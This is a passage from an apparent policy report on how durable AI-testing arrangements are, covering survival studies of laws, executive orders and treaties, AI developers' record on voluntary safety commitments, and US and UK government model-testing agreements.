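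The treaty also had an exception for measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. Because the text did not refer to what a party "considers necessary", the court decided for itself whether the embargo was necessary and found no evidence that it was. Such an exception may be the most important clause in an AI treaty, because governments already treat frontier models as a security matter. If each state could judge its own security needs, the right would be worth little in a serious dispute.

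The court ruled for Nicaragua on 27 June 1986, after the trade had stopped and almost two months after the notice year had run out. The United States had not taken part in that stage of the case. The treaty gave Nicaragua a claim to compensation but did not secure the year of trade. An evaluator who needed access to a model for 14 days before its release would have little use for a judgment 14 months later. A treaty on access would need a much faster procedure, or some penalty that took effect without a court.

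### How laws disappoint

A statute can achieve as little as a voluntary commitment. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's transparency law by publishing a bare-bones safety framework written in general terms. He sees no realistic way to make the company publish more under that law. He finds a similar gap in the federal draft, which would punish a developer for refusing an audit but may not require the developer to act on a bad result.

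Laws can also be slow to start working. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report. OpenAI's blueprint relies on tests for loss of control and for AI that speeds up its own development. These tests do not exist yet, and the blueprint would have CAISI develop them with the companies CAISI evaluates. Khan worries that any agency free to update its own standards is constantly open to influence from the most technically capable party, here the developers. Her partial remedy is the ordinary procedure for binding federal rules, which requires public notice, a comment period and a reasoned basis for each change. This procedure helps protect against capture, but it adds to the delay.

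Even a duty created by Congress depends on the executive for enforcement. An opinion article in Democracy Journal, *America Needs Independent Regulators*, argues that with the White House controlling the independent agencies, loyalty will decide whether officials enforce the law. The courts have weakened agencies too. *Governing AI Without Agencies* explains that companies can now challenge agency rules more easily, and that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. It therefore expects much of the regulation in the near term to be industry self-regulation. Supporters of detailed statutes could draw the opposite lesson, because a duty that Congress spells out leaves less for an agency to interpret. Bullock also sees some value in a law that officials neglect, because later officials who took the risks more seriously could use its powers.

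Most of these complaints also apply to voluntary promises, which can be vague, late and written by the companies themselves. But unlike a weak promise, a weak federal statute can remove stronger state laws. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years. Bullock thinks courts would read this broadly, and that it would block stronger laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. He therefore considers the draft worse than nothing as written, although he calls its federal framework the best yet proposed. Khan adds that if Congress displaced state laws before the federal tests were ready, neither regime would be working for a while. Some groups want preemption for its own sake, such as the International Center for Law & Economics, which urges Congress to displace state and local rules on AI design. A campaign for a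 federal AI law could easily produce preemption without the testing.

### Testing the theory

Much of this case is theoretical, but it can be tested. If hurdles to repeal matter, American statutes should outlast executive orders by a wide margin, and the gap should be smaller in Britain, where statutes are easier to repeal. If the commitment problem explains broken promises, developers should have broken them mainly when competition was fiercest. Promises kept during intense competition would count against that explanation, as would promises that lapsed when competition was weak, which would suggest neglect.

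A legal duty is worth more than a promise only if officials enforce it against a company they would rather not offend, or if someone else can sue to enforce it. The test of a treaty is whether inspectors kept getting in while the two governments were quarrelling, since friendly governments rarely need a treaty to give each other access. No theory of commitment can settle the political question of whether Congress can pass a testing law without giving up stronger state laws to get the votes.

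## How long laws, executive orders and treaties last

Political scientists and lawyers have measured how long laws, executive orders, agencies and treaties last. Their results support the theory about hurdles to repeal less clearly than one might expect. None of them studied access to AI systems, which is too recent to have a statistical record, but their figures give a rough idea of how long each kind of arrangement survives and when it is most at risk.

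### Hazard rates

Most of these studies estimate a hazard rate, which is the chance that an arrangement still in force at the start of a year ends during that year. If T is the year in which it ends, the hazard in year t is

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t).

If a constant share h of the remaining arrangements ends each year (the hazard), the share that survives n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. At a hazard of 5%, 66% of arrangements survive eight years, the length of two presidential terms, compared with 17% at a hazard of 20%.

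An average yearly risk can obscure when an agreement is most likely to end. Suppose a testing agreement has a 2% chance of ending in an ordinary year and a 30% chance in the year after a change of government. Over eight years with one such change, it has a 0.98⁷ × 0.7, or 61%, chance of surviving. A steady risk of 6% a year gives the same result, but planning around 6% would badly underestimate the risk in the year after the change.

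Many arrangements are still in force when the data stop, and leaving them out would make lifetimes look too short. Researchers therefore use survival analysis, a method from medicine, which counts each arrangement as at risk until the last year it is observed. In a common version, the Cox model, the hazard is h₀(t) × exp(βx), where h₀(t) is the baseline hazard and x is a characteristic, such as whether the presidency has changed party. That characteristic multiplies the hazard by exp(β). If exp(β) is 2, a 5% yearly hazard becomes about 10%, and eight-year survival falls from 66% to 43%.

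### Statutes, programmes and agencies

Congress seldom repeals a major law outright. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) count 89 major repeals from 1877 to 2012, fewer than one a year. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* (2015) describes their survival model of when repeals happen. Repeals cluster when the majority party is united and has just returned from a long period in the minority, as the Republicans had after the 1994 elections. Even a determined majority can fail, as when members held more than fifty votes from 2013 to 2016 on repealing the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, without repealing it.

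A count of repeals misses the laws that Congress weakens by amendment. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied why Congress soon strengthens or weakens some significant laws but leaves others unchanged. They trace part of the difference to conditions when the law passed, especially divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate. They also argue that complex laws change more often because their effects are uncertain at first. An AI testing law passed in 2027 would come from a divided government and would probably be complex, so amendment seems a bigger danger to it than repeal.

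Programmes created by law are less secure than the laws themselves. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell examined all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. They found that programmes were often cut, altered or eliminated, and more often when Congress changed party. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said they estimated that a programme had a 4 to 5% chance of "mutating or dying" in each year of its first decade. At that rate, between 60% and 66% of programmes would reach their tenth year without either happening.

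Agencies often disappear too. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) reports that 62% of the US agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a summary of the same article, gives 251 of 426 agencies, which is 59%. Only about 15% of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 had ended by 1973. Some of this gap is probably because many of the 1923 agencies had already survived their early years, whereas Lewis followed agencies from their creation. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are young, so Lewis's agencies are the better comparison.

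*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) models politicians who take a risk when they create an agency, since it may bungle its task or defy their wishes, and who learn about its quality only from occasional events. Closing an agency is costly and irreversible, so politicians have a reason to wait for more evidence. An agency is therefore not necessarily most at risk in its first year, and a testing institute might be fairly safe until a conspicuous failure.

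In Britain, where a government with a majority meets fewer obstacles, ministers between 1989 and 2012 tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be closed than those that met them. A testing institute therefore can't rely on a good record to keep a new minister from closing it.

### Executive orders

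Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, applied survival analysis to American executive orders from 1937 to 2013. Her results supported her expectations that presidents revoke more of the orders signed by their political opponents, and more of those signed when one party held both Congress and the presidency. She reasoned that orders signed under one-party control involve less compromise.

In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky corrected and extended her data. They found 20 missing revocations and 65 orders attributed to the wrong revoking president. Correcting these errors made little difference to the results, but adding or dropping control variables changed the size of most effects and sometimes reversed them. The most robust result was that an order is more likely to be revoked when the current president disagrees with the one who signed it. About 23% of the revocations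 in the original data came from a single Reagan order of 1986, which cancelled more than 360 orders that the White House described as obsolete or inactive.

To avoid some of these problems, Lowande and Poznansky asked a simpler question, whether an order was revoked in the next presidential term, using nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. Presidents had never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders. The chance of revocation in the following term was 11%, or roughly 3% a year, and it was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* reports a smaller difference, with annual reversals averaging 7.8% after a change of party and 7.1% otherwise. It suggests this is because most orders are routine and administrative.

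Contested orders are much less secure than the average order. Reagan barred foreign aid to organisations that provide abortions. Clinton reversed the policy, George W. Bush restored it, Obama reversed it again, Trump restored and expanded it, and Biden revoked it. A later president could also revoke an order on AI testing, as has already happened to Biden's.

What an order does also affects how long it lasts. Presidents had revoked 21% of the orders whose effects are hard to undo, such as those selling land or moving property, compared with 30% of the others. Access to AI models is easy to undo. A published test report survives a change of policy, but evaluators need fresh access for every new model, so a revocation takes effect at the next release. Trump's June 2026 order on AI resembles the orders that are easy to undo.

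An executive order can last longer if it strengthens people who will defend it. *Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a formal model in which a sympathetic president acts alone on behalf of a weak interest group. The action starts a feedback loop that reduces opposition to the policy, so a later president may leave it in place. An order that gave a large auditing industry steady work might have this effect, but a framework that depends on a few evaluators, whom developers may turn away, probably wouldn't.

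Executive orders face a hazard of about 3% a year and programmes established by law face 4 to 5%, which seems to contradict the theory, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The programme figure includes alterations, while the order figure covers only formal revocation, and many orders attract too little interest for anyone to revoke them. Lowande and Poznansky note that scholars have not explicitly compared how long legislative and executive policies last. The claim that statutes outlast orders may well be right, but it rests mostly on theory and individual cases.

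### Treaties and executive agreements

The United States makes agreements that bind it under international law in two main ways. A treaty in the American sense needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement does not, and Congress has usually authorised it in advance through an ordinary law. Either could give foreign evaluators a right of access.

Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared how long Senate-approved treaties and executive agreements last. He checked whether agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012 still appeared each year in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's official list. The treaties lasted significantly longer in a survival analysis that controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and the degree of divided government.

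Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko did not control for how long the parties meant the agreement to last. She examined a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end date. Some agreements with planned end dates were part of long-running cooperation. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas for a limited period, and later agreements changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%, and Koremenos argues that African producers, whose output was growing, would not have accepted permanent quotas.

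AI changes quickly and nobody knows what testers will need in five years, so the parties to an agreement may want to replace it early. If Britain and Google DeepMind replaced their 36-month memorandum with a better one in the third year, that would be a failure in a count like Nyarko's, even though testing had continued. Nyarko's reply is that a country that doubts its partner's reliability may insist on a short term, so an early end date can itself be a sign of weak commitment.

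States can also leave an agreement before it ends. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) defines denunciation or withdrawal clauses as provisions that let a state leave a treaty it had joined. About 70% of the agreements in Koremenos's wider research have such clauses, but states rarely use them. Between 1945 and 2010, states ratified multilateral treaties 74,255 times and withdrew unilaterally 572 times, or about one withdrawal for every 130 ratifications. This ratio is not a yearly withdrawal rate, because some of those ratifications were decades old by 2010 and others were new.

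The political scientist Averell Schmidt finds that withdrawing from a treaty damages relations with the other members, which then ratify fewer agreements with the state that left. This may discourage exits, but they may also be rare because many treaties require little. Koremenos argues that the short-term coffee agreements probably required more of the United States than the permanent convention against racial discrimination. A treaty under which governments promised to "encourage" access to AI models could last for decades without any evaluator gaining access.

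### The selection problem

Governments may put the commitments they care about most into treaties, the stronger legal form. Treaties could then outlast executive agreements even if the form itself had no effect on how long they last.

Suppose there are 100 important agreements, each with a 2% chance of ending every year, and 100 minor ones, each with a 10% chance. Governments make 80 of the important ones and 20 of the minor ones into treaties, and the rest into executive agreements. After ten years, 72% of the treaties survive, against 44% of the executive agreements. The 28-point gap comes entirely from how governments sorted the agreements.

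Nyarko's controls rule out the possibility that treaties last longer only because they cover more durable subjects or involve friendlier countries. But two defence agreements with the same ally can differ greatly in importance, and Nyarko is cautious about cause and effect. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs*, points out that senators often force the choice of form. They insisted on a treaty for the SALT II nuclear agreement with the Soviet Union and for a later agreement with Russia on nuclear reductions. Senators probably insist most when they expect large benefits or drawbacks, and such agreements may last longer whatever their form.

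Selection could also bias studies of executive orders, because presidents decide what to put in them. For example, the orders that last longest might simply be the trivial ones. Lowande and Poznansky checked this against an existing measure of importance for 3,512 orders and found that the ones with lasting effects tended to be more significant. Thrower controlled for factors such as press coverage, length and whether the order concerned foreign policy, but the results depend heavily on which controls are included.

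This problem affects the studies of agencies and programmes less, because their main findings compare periods, not legal forms. An agency doesn't become less important on the day its opponents take office, so a jump in closures at that point is fairly good evidence that politics caused it. But this evidence shows only when arrangements are in danger, not whether a stronger legal form would have saved them. Ragusa and Birkhead, like Maltzman and Shipan, study only statutes, so they can't show that a statute is safer than a promise on the same matter.

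The problem takes a different form with voluntary commitments, because a developer promises only the access it expects to be willing to give. Its promise may last because it requires little, and a statute that required more might face much stronger opposition.

### What counts as an ending

The studies mostly measure whether laws, executive orders and treaties formally survive. For each study, the table gives an example of an AI access arrangement that would still count as surviving after outsiders had lost useful access.

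| Study | What counts as an ending | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ragusa and Birkhead | Repeal of a major law | A testing statute that no official enforces |
| Lowande and Poznansky | Formal revocation of an order | A framework under which no developer offers a model |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | Elimination of a programme, with cuts and alterations counted as well | A fully funded testing programme that gets models only after release |
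| Lewis | Termination of an agency | An institute with staff but no unreleased models |
| Nyarko | Disappearance from the State Department's list | An agreement whose inspectors never get in |

Whether a law counts as having lasted depends on the definition used. Lewis's study lists the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, as a terminated agency. Congress stopped funding it in 1995 but never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so a study of repeals would count that law as a survivor. Swaine uses the phrase "zombie pacts" for international agreements that stay on the official list long after they have become irrelevant. He adds that the list can also include agreements that a party is violating.

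Formal counts can also record an ending when the work continued. CAISI kept testing models after its name changed in 2025, but a count could treat the change as the end of one agency and the start of another. For similar reasons, Greasley and Hanretty (2016), who study agency closures in a parliamentary system, distinguish the end of an agency from the end of its policy.

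## Whether AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

A company can drop a promise without formally repealing it, so counting repeals doesn't show how long promises last. The only way to find out is to compare what companies promised with what they did later. The companies' commitments to the Biden White House are a good place to start because they are more than three years old and researchers have scored the companies on them in detail. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

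### A scorecard for the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each of which quotes the original text. A company earned a mark if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

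The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average is 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its results. The difference seems to come entirely from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has full marks in the table of scores but is listed elsewhere in the paper among the companies that scored zero.

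Several of the indicators bear on outside access. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.)

| What the company's documents had to show | Companies with the mark | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming by outsiders | 8 of 16 | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Sharing non-public information with a government | 2 of 16 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
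| Bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses in AI systems | 4 of 16 | Anthropic, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| AI systems included in an existing bug bounty | 7 of 16 | Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 of 16 | Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |

Two indicators on bounties measure the commitment on third-party reporting. Companies averaged 34% on it, and eight scored zero. Sharing information with a government comes closest to outside access. OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for this through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

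Half the companies earned the mark for outside red-teaming, but it was easy to earn. The companies had promised to draw on "independent domain experts" when testing major releases, with no minimum time or depth. Anthropic earned its mark by describing its work with outside biosecurity experts and its part in a red-teaming challenge. It would have earned the same mark for giving evaluators a month with an unrestricted model.

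### What the scores measure

The rubric measures what companies had disclosed by one date. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they were doing, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Which is more likely depends on the commitment. A company has good reasons to keep secret how it secures its model weights. But a company that pays outsiders to find flaws wants them to know about the offer, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the zeros for third-party reporting probably do reflect inaction.

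Four indicators concern watermarks and other ways to identify AI-made audio and images, and companies that made neither got all four marks automatically. Apple, which does have models that generate such content, got none of these four marks and only four overall.

The researchers also rejected some of the companies' own accounts. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limits. The researchers credited this as public reporting, but gave credit for information sharing only if the information went beyond what was public. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty, but did not say that the bounty covered its AI systems.

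Scores from a single date can't show whether companies kept up a practice or adopted it because of the commitments. A company that stopped outside testing in January 2025 would keep its score, and one that had always planned to test would score the same as one that tested because of its promise. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories scored higher on average (69%, against 45% for the September group) because the commitments already suited how they worked.

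Earlier reporting reached similar conclusions. In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, who thought that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. He said that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models. Five months later, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both marks for bounties, so either OpenAI had widened its programme or they used a less strict standard. Stein-Perlman also said that Meta did not seem to test whether its models could copy themselves, which the commitments explicitly mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

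### Early access after Bletchley

Some commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether the companies kept them. For outside access, the most important of these is the testing pledge from Bletchley Park, where Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In June, Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* had reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would offer British researchers early access to new models. The summit text was less specific. According to the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, companies and governments recognised that both had a crucial role in testing models before and after release, and agreed that governments had a role in seeing that outside testing took place. This does not oblige any particular company to hand over any particular model. In the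 press release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic welcomed the new British institute, but neither mentioned giving it models.

Accounts of the deal differ on who promised what. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists nine names, including Meta, Mistral AI and Amazon Web Services. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* names only Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as committing to give the AI Safety Institute pre-release access. UKTN (2023) found it unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

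Early in 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found risks, according to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. By then the institute had access to unreleased models such as Google's Gemini Ultra. Later that spring Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let the institute test their next models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't keep "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

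Others disputed the report. One commentator wrote online that people at the British institute and at one of the developers had privately called it badly wrong, but could say little because information about unreleased models was secret. If so, the developer had given access but could not easily prove it. Without a list of which models the institute had tested and when, outsiders couldn't tell whether developers had kept their promises.

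The pledge eventually led to working access. In 2025 the institute had Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, though only for a few days. In 2026 Britain lost early access to American models for a time. The Bletchley text set no terms, so no one can say with confidence whether the 2025 access met the pledge or the 2026 loss broke it.

The developers' first safety policies had the same weakness. In the three policies reviewed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the companies said they intended to explore accountability mechanisms, such as third-party oversight. A company could keep that promise by discussing such mechanisms without adopting any.

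### Missing frameworks and late reports

The commitments from the AI summit in Seoul are easier to check because they required a document by a certain date. The UK government published them on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that sixteen companies had promised not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. The companies also committed to publishing a safety framework, a document setting out how they would judge and manage severe risks, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

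The deadline led many developers to publish safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists every published framework with its date, and seven developers published their first between 3 and 17 February 2025. By March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of the 16 original signatories. The timing is better evidence for voluntary commitments than anything in the White House scores, because it is hard to see why so many companies would have published in the same fortnight without the promise.

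The other six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Zhu counted twelve developers with published frameworks a year and a half after the deadline, and none of these six was among them. These are the clearest broken promises on record, and there are few explanations for them. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, leaves extreme risks to government guidance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of leading developers. The index also found that Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI. Some of the six could argue that they build nothing dangerous enough to need a framework, but they all promised to publish one.

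Even a company that met the deadline did not have to give outsiders access to its AI systems. The Seoul commitments were meant to secure three outcomes. The closest to outside access is transparency to external stakeholders, which a company can provide by publishing a document.

The 2023 commitments also called for public reports on new models, including their safety evaluations. Outsiders need these reports to learn which evaluators, if any, tested a model. In 2025 several came late or not at all:

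- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card, the document describing a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. It explained that it had regarded the first release as experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, on the ground that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

OpenAI's explanation is consistent with the text it signed in July 2023, which covers only models more powerful than the industry frontier of the time. Google's explanation is weaker because people outside the company were already using the model. xAI never signed the 2023 commitments, so its delay did not break a promise to the White House.

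### Rewritten safety policies

Developers have also rewritten their safety policies, sometimes for good reasons, such as learning that their first idea was bad. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who was relying on the old text can no longer do so.

Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' policies, across twelve revisions. Zhu counted changes to what a commitment required, such as who had to act, what triggered the duty, or whether the company "will" or "may" do something. Of 306 such changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The same revisions added 173 new commitments. If these additions also count as changes, the 75% share falls to 48%.

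Zhu also checked whether companies' own accounts of their revisions disclosed the changes. Where companies published an account, they left out 30% of the changes and described another 34% too vaguely for a reader to know what had changed. Weakened commitments went unidentified more often than strengthened ones, though that difference disappears if vague descriptions count as disclosure.

These figures need some caution because Zhu coded the changes with help from Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the developers under study, and no second person coded them independently. Zhu has published the quotations behind each judgment so others can check them, and the share of changes coded as weakening is still 67% with Anthropic left out.

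Only 20 of the changes concerned outside parties, but some of them bear directly on access.

OpenAI's December 2023 Preparedness Framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. The April 2025 version dropped that promise and leaves third-party evaluation to the company's discretion. OpenAI listed twelve changes in that revision but did not mention or explain this one. In practice, however, the company seems to have moved toward more outside access. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with outside testers.

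xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to outside red-teaming of its safeguards. The August 2025 revision dropped that commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also found this. xAI has published no account of any of its revisions. Two days after the August version appeared, xAI replaced the file without changing the date. The new file removed "AISI", the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute, from the organisations with which xAI had identified topics for its biological-weapons filter. Zhu did not count this as a change to a commitment, but it removed a public mention of outside involvement.

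Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include plans for security audits, with independent testing by expert red-teamers. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped them. A separate compliance document now describes security controls less specifically, as "regularly tested and independently reviewed", but Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 did not connect that document to the dropped plans. Anthropic published a marked-up comparison of old and new text for five of the policy's seven revisions, but not for this one, the largest.

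Anthropic explained the biggest change in version 3.0, which ended its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". Anthropic now promises to delay development when it is clearly ahead of its competitors, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI openly listed a similar change in its 2025 version, which lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards.

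Both companies therefore included competition in the terms of their promises, as the theory of credible commitment would predict. The evidence on outside access is weaker, because neither OpenAI nor xAI gave a reason when it dropped its commitment to outside testers. Neglect or legal caution would explain those changes about as well as competition would.

Law can also weaken a voluntary commitment. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning with its regulatory obligations. As new laws take effect, some companies will probably settle at the legal minimum instead of keeping stronger policies of their own for the law to build on.

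Stelling and colleagues add that a changed document doesn't prove changed practice. A company might strengthen its internal process while simplifying the public text, or do the reverse. OpenAI may have weakened its text while strengthening its practice. There is little public evidence either way for xAI.

### The newest scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest grades in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The risk assessment section covers outside testing before release, independent review of a company's own evaluations, and bug bounties. The top three companies each got a C+ in this section, and of the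 other six, only Meta and xAI avoided an F.

The index fills some of the gaps in the White House study. It repeats most of its indicators in each edition, which makes it possible to track changes. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, OpenAI's grade had fallen from a C+, xAI's had fallen from a D, and Meta's had risen from a D. The index also includes a survey with questions about outside testing before release, which five of the nine companies answered. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing what competitors might do.

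But the grades measure the panel's opinion of a company's practices, so a company can fully keep a modest promise and still get a failing grade. Some indicators are also only loosely related to safety practice, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence or answered the institute's own survey.

Other scorecards rate the promises themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. These scores help explain how a company can comply with its framework and still give outsiders very little, since most frameworks require little of the company.

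### Evidence that would settle the question

Testing whether a commitment lasts requires tracking it through successive model releases, and no scorecard does this. The most useful evidence would be a dated log of the access that outside evaluators had before every frontier release since 2023. Developers and evaluators already have this information and could publish it after each release, when the model's existence is no longer secret. Such a log would have settled the argument over British access in 2024 within weeks.

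The log would need to be long to show that a developer reliably keeps its commitments. Suppose a developer promises an evaluator 14 days with each model and keeps that promise for ten releases in a row. If its chance of breaking the promise at each release is p, the chance of keeping it all ten times is (1 − p)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%. Ten kept promises therefore can't rule out a developer that breaks its word one time in four, and ruling out one that does so one time in ten would take about 30. Some developers now release models every few weeks, so the data could build up quickly if anybody published it.

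The calculation gives every release equal weight, but the most important ones are those where testing was a burden to the developer. If the log included dates, researchers could check whether access got shorter when a rival had just launched, or after January 2025, when the White House lost interest in the commitments. If access got shorter at random, or when staff left, a reminder from a government office might be enough to restore it.

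Two further comparisons would help separate the effect of a promise from what companies would have done anyway. Researchers could rescore the 2023 signatories on the same 30 indicators, leaving out the automatic marks. They could also compare the signatories with developers that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral, although those companies differ in many other ways.

Rewritten promises need a different remedy, and Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California and the EU already require some explanation of revisions, but in Zhu's small sample, companies were no more open after California's law took effect in January 2026 than before. A list of changes would at least let an evaluator learn, before the next model's release, that a developer had removed a right of access.

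Compliance with the 2026 accord is easier to check than compliance with earlier commitments because the accord sets dates and covers only six companies. But it will take at least another year of releases to learn whether its auditors see anything the companies would prefer to withhold.

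## Government testing agreements under new governments in the United States and Britain

A government can leave an agency testing agreement as easily as a developer can, and both the United States and Britain have changed governments since their institutes began testing models. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025. In Britain, Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer, also of Labour, as prime minister in July 2026. Testing continued after all three changes, but the new governments changed its purpose and dropped some of the related rules and plans. The Trump administration also told the American institute to stop publishing its results.

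### Biden's order and the first agreements

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, contained the only compulsory part of the American arrangement. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defence. The requirement applied to companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequences. They had to tell the government their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of their own red-team tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but had not finalised it when Biden left office.

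The order gave officials no right to test models themselves, and that access came from voluntary agreements. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the order also established the US AI Safety Institute, which announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements let the institute examine major new models before and after release. Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

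Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and three days later signed a replacement whose stated aim was to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The reporting duty had no other basis, so it ended too. The Defense Production Act gives a president the power to require such reports, but Trump chose not to use it. The two testing agreements rested on the consent of the companies and the institute, so revoking the order did not affect them.

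The compulsory part of the arrangement was therefore the first to end. How tightly an arrangement binds developers has little bearing on whether a new president can end it. Biden's order bound developers quite tightly, but his successor was free to revoke it.

### A new name and a new purpose

The institute kept testing models, but partly for different reasons. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that he would turn it into a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). He renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". Axios had reported that its focus would probably move from AI safety to AI acceleration. CAISI has since evaluated models including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump also told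 it to study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

The three new agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, followed on 5 May 2026. CAISI renegotiated the two agreements from 2024, ending their original terms but keeping the relationships. It said the purpose was to support voluntary product improvements and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. Its evaluators could now test models in classified environments, and experts from other agencies could join them through the TRAINS Taskforce. The arrangement had grown since Biden left office, with more developers and a wider range of officials able to take part.

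The total of more than 40 evaluations is limited evidence because it includes tests done after release. The announcement also gives no dates, so the total doesn't show whether testing sped up or slowed down after January 2025. But some of the models were still unreleased, and since frontier models go out of date within months, CAISI must have received them fairly recently. This is good evidence that CAISI had working access more than a year after the change of government.

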